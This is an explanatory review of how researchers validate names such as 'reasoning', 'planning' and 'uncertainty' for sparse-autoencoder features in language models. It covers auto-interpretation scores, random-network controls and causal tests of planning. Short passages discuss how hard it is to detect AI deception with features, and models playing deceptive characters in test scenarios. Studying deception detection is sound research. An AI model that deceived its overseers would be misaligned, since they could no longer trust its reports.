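# Validating Labels for Cognitive-Process Features in Language Models: "Reasoning", "Planning" and "Uncertainty"

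## What it means to name a feature inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It calculates these probabilities using large arrays of numbers, called its internal activity. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. One common method splits the activity into thousands or millions of components called features, and people or other models give each feature a short name. Some names describe the text, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "Arabic script". Names such as "reasoning", "planning" and "uncertainty" describe what the model is doing, which is a stronger claim and much harder to check.

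### From tokens to features

A model first looks up a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, for each token in its input. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a shared channel, in which each layer takes the current vector at a position, computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention modules compute their updates using information from other positions, so the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

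Single neurons, each of which is one number in one of these arrays, are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the model fits more concepts into a vector than the vector has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that nobody has established for large models.

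A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover such directions. Let x be the model's activity at one token and one layer. The SAE computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

where training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first line, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list f of feature strengths. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of x by adding up the columns of D, each multiplied by its strength. Each column is a direction in the model's activity, and that direction is the feature. If feature 12 has strength 4 at some token, it contributes four times column 12 to the reconstruction there. Training minimises

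‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

over a large body of text. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty: every active feature costs something, so the SAE ends up accounting for each token with only a few of them, and λ sets the price. Researchers hold the columns of D at length one, since tiny strengths and huge columns would otherwise escape the penalty. Newer SAEs, such as those that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released for Google's Gemma 3 models, penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths. A related device, the transcoder, learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, where an SAE reproduces its own input.

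The method works on large models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations.

The SAE's training objective doesn't refer to meaning, so training yields numbered columns without names. A person or a language model usually names each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that these passages cover at most half of what a feature does. They show what activates the feature, which the encoder determines, but not what the feature adds to the residual stream, which the decoder determines.

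Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for a component inside the model and for the thing in the input that the component stands for. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. Barez and colleagues include both in their definition, which requires a feature to predict a concept and causally bear on it. By that definition, researchers can call something a "reasoning feature" only after showing both. In everyday usage, any column of D counts as a feature, even before anyone knows what it does. An advantage of this looser usage is that the name remains a hypothesis.

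### Tools for testing a name

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from the model's activity. For instance, a probe can learn to tell nouns from verbs by training on the activity for thousands of words labeled "noun" or "verb". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that a probe finds correlations, and that the model may not use what the probe detects.

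Steering changes a feature while the model runs, either by adding the feature's direction to the model's activity or by fixing the feature's strength at a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum strength, Claude described itself as the bridge.

Removal sets a feature to zero, or projects its direction out of the activity, to test whether the output depended on it. Setting feature 12 above to zero means subtracting four times column 12. Liu and Deng removed features whose directions pointed at a cluster of related tokens. The score of the most closely associated token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, versus 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features of the same size.

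Activation patching copies activity from a run on one input into a run on another. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher copies activity from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the copied activity carried the difference between the two prompts. The test doesn't show anything about what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

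### What a label can claim

The weakest kind of label is a claim that a certain token or format is present, such as Arabic script or a closing bracket. A topic label is a stronger claim. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responds to the bridge in several languages and in photographs, so no single string of letters explains it. Both kinds are content labels because they describe what is in the text. A process label is a claim that the model is carrying out an operation, such as reasoning through a problem or planning a sentence.

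Even finding the right content label takes work. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. It could have been a feature for Python, for typing errors, or for typing errors in code, so they tested these labels on other inputs. The feature was also active on the same typo in C and Scheme and on a division by zero, but not on the same typo in English prose, and they settled on "errors in code". This label is more sophisticated, but it still describes the content of the text, which can contain errors whether or not the model was checking for them.

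Another feature from the same study is harder to label. It was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. When the researchers forced it on while Claude processed a program that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude output 3 and described the function as returning a sum. They concluded that the feature appears to represent addition that the model performs. But the weaker label "this code adds" also fits the result, because a model that misclassified the program as addition would output 3 too.

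Reading about a process is different from performing it. A model can process a novel about a liar without lying, and Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are separate things. Sharkey and colleagues think it may be hard to develop methods that distinguish features that only recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it. Williams and colleagues connect the problem to an old distinction between a proposition and a system's attitude to it. For example, believing that the house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire.

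A language model's output becomes part of its input, which complicates labeling. Once a model has written "let me check that", a feature for text about checking can be active on the tokens that follow, whether or not the model checks anything. Features for reading about a process and features for performing it will therefore tend to be active in the same parts of a transcript of the model's work.

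### The "Wait" example

Suppose an SAE feature is active on "Wait" in worked solutions to mathematics problems, in sentences like "Wait, 17 × 6 is 102, not 112." The fifty passages that activate it most all look like this, so a researcher might label it "self-correction". At least four readings fit those passages equally well. The feature might track the word "Wait", the informal thinking-aloud style, the topic of mathematics, or the model revising its answer.

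Other inputs distinguish between the readings. One uses the word "wait" in a restaurant scene: "Wait here," said the hostess, and went to find a table. Another corrects a mathematical solution without using that word: "The product above is incorrect; the value is 102." The last test is to remove the feature while the model solves problems.

| If the feature tracks… | Restaurant scene with "wait" | Revision without the word | Removal of the feature |
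|---|---|---|---|
| the word "wait" | Active | Inactive | The model writes "wait" less often, or nothing visible changes; it corrects as many mistakes as before |
| the informal style | Weak at most: the line is speech, but nobody is thinking aloud | Inactive, since the sentence is formal | Solutions become drier; the model corrects as many mistakes as before |
| the topic of mathematics | Inactive | Active, and equally active on the lines around it | Mathematical writing gets worse generally, with or without a mistake to correct |
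| the model revising its answer | Inactive | Active at the correction | The model corrects fewer mistakes, whatever words it uses |

No single column can show which reading is correct. The restaurant scene cannot distinguish mathematics from revision, since both readings predict that the feature will be inactive. The rewritten correction distinguishes them only if the researcher also looks at the neighbouring lines, or tries a change of mind about a date in a history essay. The results of removing the feature are easy to misread. Corrections may continue because other parts of the model compensate, or become less frequent because the removal did some general damage. The feature might also track a mixture, such as the word "wait" in mathematical contexts only. The researcher also needs to compare the model processing a student's corrected solution with the model correcting its own, to distinguish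 reading about a revision from performing one.

Real features appear to divide along these lines. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) used a variant of the SAE that covers two models at once, and ranked its 32,768 features by how much each one raised or lowered the probability of "wait" in a reasoning model. Strengthening many of the features that raised it soon produced strings like "WaitWait…", and the researchers think these features probably just contribute to the word. Some others, mostly among those that lowered it, made the model go back to an earlier step, express doubt or wrap up. The researchers observed these changes on a single puzzle, about three primes that sum to 100, so the evidence is only suggestive. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes the general problem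 that a feature for a cue word can separate reasoning from other text, and steering it can produce more of the cue, even though the feature encodes nothing about the reasoning.

### Why a process is harder to mark

To check a label, researchers need texts in which somebody has marked where the named thing occurs. Any reader can do this for the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had a second model grade passages from 0 to 3 for how well they matched a feature's description, and the passages that strongly activated the feature matched well. They also tested the reverse by feeding in the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in various languages, and the bridge feature was the most active of all. But they had trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds to every text that fits its name, and they expected this to be harder for more abstract features.

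"Revising an answer" has no agreed marker in the text, and the word "wait" is a poor substitute for one. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 models that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct final answers), starting from models that did not use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still used "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per thousand tokens. Models mostly pick up the word from training data; 13 of 14 models adopted it after training on written-out reasoning. A count of "wait" therefore does not measure how well a model reasons, though these results don't prove that the 17 models revise their answers silently, since accuracy can rise for other reasons. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that preventing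 a model from writing "Wait", "Hmm" and similar words made its reasoning more efficient, with an acceptable loss of usefulness.

The word "wait" has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts its occurrences by whether they come before or after the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the model tends to use "wait" to extend or reconsider its reasoning, and after the jump it uses the word as it goes back over an answer it has already reached. A feature for the word would be active in both cases, while a feature for revision in the strict sense would be active on only some of the earlier occurrences.

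Labels can also be unreliable when a judge marks the process directly. Kou and colleagues found that when a language model judges which passages contain a revision, its labels can show the opposite trend from human labels. For deception, even people may not know what to mark. Researchers often elicit deception with fictional scenarios, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model in such a scenario may be playing a deceptive character without trying to mislead anyone.

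These difficulties arise because a process label describes the computation that produced a text, and different computations can produce the same sentence. "Wait, that should be 102" may follow a fresh calculation, or it may be a stock phrase that the model learned from thousands of similar solutions, and a reader cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

Researchers therefore hold four different views about what could justify a process label. The first is that a label is right if it predicts where the feature is active. The second is that it is right if the feature plays the named part in producing the output. The third is that a psychological word such as "reasoning" needs several kinds of evidence together, much as psychologists require several kinds before they accept that a test measures anxiety. The fourth is that a label is a working name, which researchers should keep only while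 several different tools support it.

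## The first view: a label is right if it predicts where the feature is active

On this view, labeling a feature "Arabic script" predicts that it will be active on Arabic text and inactive on everything else. The label is right if the prediction holds on text that wasn't used to write the label. The same standard applies to a label for a cognitive process, such as "revising an answer".

One advantage of this view is that anyone with the model and the SAE can recompute how strongly a feature is active at a token, so two researchers who disagree about a label can try it on new text. They don't need a theory of reasoning, only agreement about which passages the label fits. The test is also cheap enough to run on more features than any team could read by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) put the cost of writing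 labels for a million features at about $200, and the cost of scoring 100,000 of them with an open model at about $590.

The method was first used on neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the 307,200 explanations scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Later that year, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to extract features from a one-layer model, and labeling soon shifted mostly from neurons to SAE features.

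### From examples to a score

Auto-interpretation has three steps. Paulo and colleagues first ran a model over ten million tokens of web text and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they then gave another model, Llama 3.1 70B, forty snippets of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked, and prompted it for a short description. Finally, a model given the description but not the feature's activity predicted that activity on other snippets.

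The choice of snippets affects the label. When the labeling model was given only the strongest examples, it wrote concise, specific labels that often failed to cover the feature's weaker activity. Labels based on examples from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too vague to mean much. Paulo and colleagues also expected poor labels for features that depend on longer stretches of text. A worked solution can run to hundreds of tokens, so a snippet may well include the word "wait" but not the mistake it refers to.

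There are several ways to score the result:

| Method | Task for the scoring model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Guess the feature's strength at each token from the label | Correlation between the guesses and the real strengths |
| Detection | Judge from the label whether each passage activates the feature | Share of correct judgements |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marks in a passage fall on the tokens that activate the feature | Share of correct judgements |
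| Generation | Write new passages that fit the label | How reliably the feature is more active on them than on random passages |

Bills and colleagues originally used simulation. Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing because a feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a label mainly has to separate active passages from inactive ones. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses generation alongside them, since the methods catch different mistakes. An overly broad label does badly at generation because many of the passages generated from it don't activate the feature. Detection exposes labels that are too narrow, since they miss passages where the feature is active. A label that names the right word but the wrong context can still do well at fuzzing. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate the labels of 81 features, the ratings had a rank correlation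 of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested each label on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random passages that don't. If the label is "self-correction" and the scoring model judges 44 of the active passages and 47 of the inactive ones correctly, the detection score is (44 + 47) / 100 = 0.91.

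That is a much easier test than finding the feature in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts. At one in 10,000, about 100 passages in a million would activate the feature, and the scoring model would find 88 of them. It would also wrongly pick 6% of the other 999,900, or 59,994 passages, so only about one in 680 of its picks would be right. The 6% is a rough estimate from three errors in 50 inactive passages, and the true rate might be far lower. A sample that small can't distinguish an error rate of 1%, at which fewer than one pick in 100 would be right, from a rate of 0.01%, at which nearly half would be.

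### When a cue and a process get the same score

Suppose one researcher labels the "Wait" feature "the word 'wait'" and another labels it "revising an answer", and that the feature actually tracks the word. The table gives the number of passages of each kind and the number on which each label correctly predicts the feature's activity.

| Passages | Number | Feature active on | "The word 'wait'" correct on | "Revising an answer" correct on |
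|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" and a revision | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| "Wait" without a revision | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A revision without "wait" | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A test that uses only the first two rows gives both labels a perfect score. With all 140 passages, the word label still scores 1.00, but the process label drops to 100/140, or 0.71. If the feature tracked revision instead, the scores would be reversed.

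The labels make the same prediction about any passage that contains both the cue and the process, or neither. Their scores can therefore differ by at most the share of test passages that contain one without the other. If 4 of 100 passages do, the scores differ by at most 0.04. Even if one label were right about all four, that would be weak evidence, because four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. A larger sample would help, provided that it includes passages with one but not the other. Contrastive selection, which picks features that are more active on worked solutions than on other prose, has the same weakness.

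A test on web text also cannot distinguish a feature for performing a revision from one for reading about it, because other people wrote the text. The model may carry out some of the same operations as the author to predict the next token, but the score does not identify which ones.

A label can also describe a feature's effect correctly but predict its activity poorly. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation, but its activity on the input has no simple description, and its label had a detection score of only 0.6. They therefore added an intervention score, which measures how well a description fits what the model writes when they strengthen the feature. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on it. A feature for planning the next sentence might well behave like the reputation feature, and its label would then score poorly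 on prediction even if it named exactly what the feature does.

### Labels on new text

A label that scores well on one sample may predict poorly on other text. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even its high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they "are simply describing a correlation". Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, then tested whether the neurons were active on all the texts that fit GPT-4's explanations and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates. This may be partly because neurons are harder to describe than SAE features.

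Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran a similar check on SAE features, using translations and rewordings. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets, added a rewording of each, and had native speakers check the rewordings. Karne then looked for features in Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it, and whose published labels described content. If "Olympic athletes" is the right label for one of these features, it should be active on all the other versions of the same sentence. The table shows how often the features were inactive on the other versions, with 95% confidence intervals.

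| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% (12.4–18.6) | 16.6% (12.5–22.0) | 20.8% (15.8–27.5) | 21.3% (15.7–29.0) |
| 31 | 9.2% (7.0–11.7) | 13.7% (11.4–16.6) | 20.4% (18.2–23.4) | 22.6% (20.4–25.1) |
| 40 | 9.1% (7.7–10.5) | 15.6% (14.0–17.3) | 22.2% (19.9–24.6) | 25.9% (23.4–28.7) |
| 53 | 7.3% (5.8–9.0) | 15.4% (13.3–17.6) | 25.6% (22.1–29.6) | 34.6% (30.7–38.6) |

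At layer 53 the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. Some of that gap comes from the design, because Karne chose features already active on the English and Russian versions. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem. The sentences were identical apart from the alphabet, but at layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (1.23–1.48), so the meaning of "Olympic athletes" can't explain the difference. Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms of text most common in the model's training data.

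The misses are not necessarily failures of the labels, for two reasons. Karne measured activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence counts as a miss. A more general feature may also have been active instead, in which case the model still represented the content. The study covers only content labels and looks for misses rather than false alarms. A process label would also need a test for false alarms, using passages that keep the wording but remove the process.

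Experts disagree with the scores in a different way. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to assess feature labels in one SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each spent about two hours inspecting features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest of the SAE's 16,384 features. In the resulting ratings, 45–51% of the features were well explained. Another 43–46% had no coherent pattern in their examples, so rewording their labels would not have helped.

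The scores were bad at identifying these incoherent features. A rule based on default score thresholds caught only 10% of them and classed 58% as well explained, whereas the experts caught 67–87%. These figures come from a set of 233 features that one of the researchers judged with help from a language model, and stricter thresholds might have caught more. The percentages for the whole SAE are even rougher, because the classifier extended the experts' judgements poorly. Averaged across all the categories of failure, the extended judgements were barely better than the rule's.

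Two features in the study show how a label can predict well and still mislead. The first was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The second was active only on "state". Each label was accurate when the expert looked at its feature alone, and only comparing the two features showed that the boundary between them was arbitrary. The label "revising an answer" could mislead in the same way. It might be correct wherever its feature was active, while an arbitrary share of the model's revisions activated some other feature.

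### More precise labels

Some of the trouble comes from writing labels in ordinary prose. Boggust and colleagues replaced prose with a small formal language. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches all forms of a word, and a *field* matches a category such as colours. A *context* limits any of these to a subject, so that "color" matches only in passages about politics, for example. In tests on GPT-2 and Gemma 2, these structured labels were about as accurate as prose labels. They were also more stable. When the labeling model was given different samples of the same GPT-2 feature's activity, it wrote an identical structured label 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two prose methods.

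Boggust and colleagues also asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would activate a feature and one near miss that would not. The experts did at least as well with the structured labels as with the prose labels on 9 of 12 features. One feature was active on forms of the phrase "expected to". Its structured label named only those words, but in the prose label the labeling model added a mental process, saying that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction. One participant relied on this addition and wrote, as a near miss, a sentence that mentioned the phrase without anticipating anything. The feature was strongly active on that sentence.

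Anyone writing a structured label for the "Wait" feature would at least have to choose between the word and a category of corrections. But the labeling language has terms only for text (symbols, lexemes, fields and contexts), not for what the model is doing, so it could describe "revising an answer" only as a kind of passage.

The evidence is less clear on whether abstract labels score worse than labels for single words. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. More specific features scored higher, though the correlation was moderate. Boggust and colleagues found that features in later layers need longer and more abstract labels, but Paulo and colleagues found that scores were lower in the earliest layers and roughly constant after that. None of these studies compares process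 labels with content labels.

### Labels for random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had run a standard analysis without correcting for the thousands of comparisons it involved. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers should similarly test their methods by running them in full on a network that has learned nothing and checking whether they still produce an explanation.

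Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this for SAE labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They replaced the trained parameters of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activity, and labeled and scored 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, especially with the larger models, fuzzing scores for the randomized models were similar to those for the trained models.

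A random network can do this well because it still receives real text. It turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and a label such as "the word 'wait'" will predict where the feature is active. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, the scores fell to near chance, which confirmed that the input matters. They also measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models but not of the random ones, and the fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference.

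Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they started the feature directions at random and kept each one within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its starting direction during training. The labels of these features had an average detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Some of the labels sounded abstract, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". This test is a weaker control than a random network, because the language model was already trained, a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, and the encoder was free to learn when each feature should be active. When they fixed the encoder's directions at random instead, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7.

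These results undermine the inference that an SAE with a high average score has found something the model learned. Both groups of researchers say the results don't rule out that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also note that scores did separate trained from random networks in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, and that other researchers found SAEs much better at extracting structure from chess games when the network was trained.

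The random networks are consistent with the first view. If "the word 'wait'" predicts where a random network's feature is active, then by this standard it is the right label. But the comparison shows that a label can be right in this sense and imply little about what the network is doing. A random network has no learned procedure for revising answers, but if its "wait" feature were active in the same passages as a trained model's, "revising an answer" would get the same score in both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the general mistake as measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. It recommends reporting each result alongside the same analysis of randomised versions. Twenty of them are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, since a real result that beats all twenty has a p-value of 1/21.

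### Labels as hypotheses

The same paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them. Defenders of auto-interpretation can similarly reply that a label is a first guess, and that if it fails on Serbian or on a restaurant scene, the researcher has learned something and can write a better one. On this view, the tests are too easy, and researchers need harder passages rather than a different standard.

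There is some evidence that this works. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise each explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses the results of earlier hypotheses about a feature to write several new ones, then ranks them against each other. Paulo and colleagues say that their scores need better inactive examples. For the "Wait" feature, that means adding the examples in the last two rows of the table above. Random web pages will rarely contain them, so someone has to write them with the rival label in mind.

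The reply works against rival labels that predict different activity on some text, as long as someone thinks of the rival and can recognise the process in a passage. It doesn't help when two labels predict the same activity on all text. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. Both descriptions predict activity on every full stop and nowhere else, so no choice of passages can distinguish them. Removing the neuron might distinguish them, by showing whether the model then makes mistakes in capitalisation or in counting sentences.

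## The second view: a label is right if the feature plays the named part in producing the output

On the second view, the right label for the full-stop neuron describes what the neuron contributes to the model's output, even though both labels predict its activity equally well.

Researchers have developed this view furthest for planning. They have worked out what a planning feature would have to do and tested more than twenty language models to see whether anything in them does it.

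### Two conditions for representing a concept

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the network processes instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating the part must eliminate or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. In Freiesleben's example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve ordinary addition problems without it.

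Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, apply these conditions to SAE features and point out that auto-interpretation leaves out a feature's effect on the output. Even a label with a perfect detection score therefore meets only the condition about activity.

The addition example also shows why activity is harder to check for a process. Ronge and colleagues take the activity condition to mean that a feature responds to a concept in the input. That works for coffee, but addition happens whenever the network adds, whatever the text is about, and a researcher has to identify those cases before checking whether a feature is active in them. Planning researchers have mostly dealt with this by defining planning through its effects, so their labels depend almost entirely on the condition about function.

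### Why predicting a later word is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a probe's success at predicting a later word from a model's activity would not be evidence of planning. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could easily predict at 4 that 10 will come three numbers later, because 4 determines everything that follows. But the model only has to add two each time, and it doesn't write 6 in order to get to 10.

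They also demonstrated this gap in an experiment. They had models continue a children's story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the activity at the last token of the prompt. The probe did fairly well on Llama 3 8B, scoring 0.6–0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the activity at that token, at every layer, with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If this activity determined which animal would appear, the model should have switched to the other one. Every model they tested did so less than 10% of the time. This shows that the activity the probe read had little control over the choice. Something else in the model may still have settled on an animal, because the model could consult earlier words of the original story. The sentences also gave no sign that the model had prepared for a particular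 animal. In "A small, curious fox", for example, the words before "fox" would fit a cat equally well.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore require two causal effects. Suppose the input has n tokens. In forward planning, a representation of some word causes the model to output that word at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so at least one other token comes first. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to output a context that suits the word. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin," a model may already represent Austin by the time it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. For backward planning, the representation would also have to cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" follows naturally whatever the capital is.

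### The rhyming couplet

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provided the first causal evidence for both effects. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen "rabbit" first and then written a line that led there. The researchers expected it to improvise instead, starting the line without a particular ending in mind and then finding a word that fit both the sense and the rhyme.

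They traced what contributed to "rabbit" with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered which others on a single input. The features came from a transcoder with 30 million features across all the model's layers. Much of the influence came from the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later contributed to the final word.

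When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words while strengthening a feature for "green" from another poem, and repeated this at each token in turn. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, strengthening the features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

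The evidence for backward planning comes from the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features also increased the activation of features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Without the "rabbit" features, the model dropped the comparison and wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit".

The 70% measures only forward planning, since it counts final words and not how well the lines lead up to them. In one of the published successes, a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green", a line that does little to prepare the reader for "green". The case for backward planning rests on a few worked examples. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

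### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Backward planning is hard to measure in verse because a line can prepare for its last word in many ways. Hanna and Ameisen chose a task with only two options, "a" and "an". The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should lead to "an accountant", and the model has to choose the article before it writes the noun. They collected 458 descriptions of occupations and objects, 353 calling for "a" and 105 for "an", and gave them to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

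The models were scored on recall, the share of cases calling for a given article in which the model predicted it. All five models scored above 0.8 on "a", but that means little, because a model that always writes "a" would score 1. On "an", the 0.6B and 1.7B models scored zero, the 14B model scored above 0.8, and the 4B and 8B models fell in between. Failure to work out the answer doesn't seem to explain the smaller models' low scores. In a similar task, some dogs leave, and the model has to write "there is" or "there are" before the number remaining. The small models got the number right but wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

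Tracing showed a similar pattern in many examples. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the article. They increased the activation of features for writing "accountant", and both groups together increased the activation of features for writing "an". To test this on the whole dataset, Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either made the expected noun more likely or had that noun in at least five of the ten passages where it was most active.

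On examples the model got right, they set these features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. On examples it got wrong, they raised the features to five times their usual strength, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so those models apparently have much of the mechanism but don't activate it strongly enough. As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen features active at the same token. Zeroing random features sometimes did harm, as such interventions often do, but amplifying them did not help, so the amplification result is more convincing than the zeroing result.

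Neither intervention had much effect on the examples that call for "a". A likely reason is that "a" is the default, so the model needs information about the noun only to choose "an". Planning features were about as numerous on these examples as on the "an" examples. The same kind of feature, active at the same point in the same kind of sentence, therefore affected the article when it was "an" but hardly affected it when it was "a".

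These experiments measured the article but not whether the noun followed. The evidence for the forward effect comes from the tracing and from a separate test in which Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the same features while the models continued unrelated children's stories. The models then often wrote the noun.

### Rhyming without planning

The same models did much less planning in verse. Hanna and Ameisen had them complete 985 couplets, and the 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. It improvised more than Haiku did, writing most of the second line without regard to the rhyme. Then features for approaching the end of a line caused it to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it needed, such as "-ayed" from "stayed".

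To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those from another couplet. The larger models then ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words before the rhyme changed as well. To check whether those words suited the new rhyme, the researchers deleted the last word of each new line and had the model supply another while they kept steering towards the new rhyme. They did the same with the original lines. If the model had chosen the earlier words to fit the new rhyme, the new lines should have been easier to finish with it than the original lines, but the success rate was about the same for both.

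The researchers found hints of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, the 14B model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", active before it had finished the phrase "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features in children's stories, the model sometimes produced a whole suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". Even with the 14B model, only 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense up to that point and had preceding words adapted to fit it.

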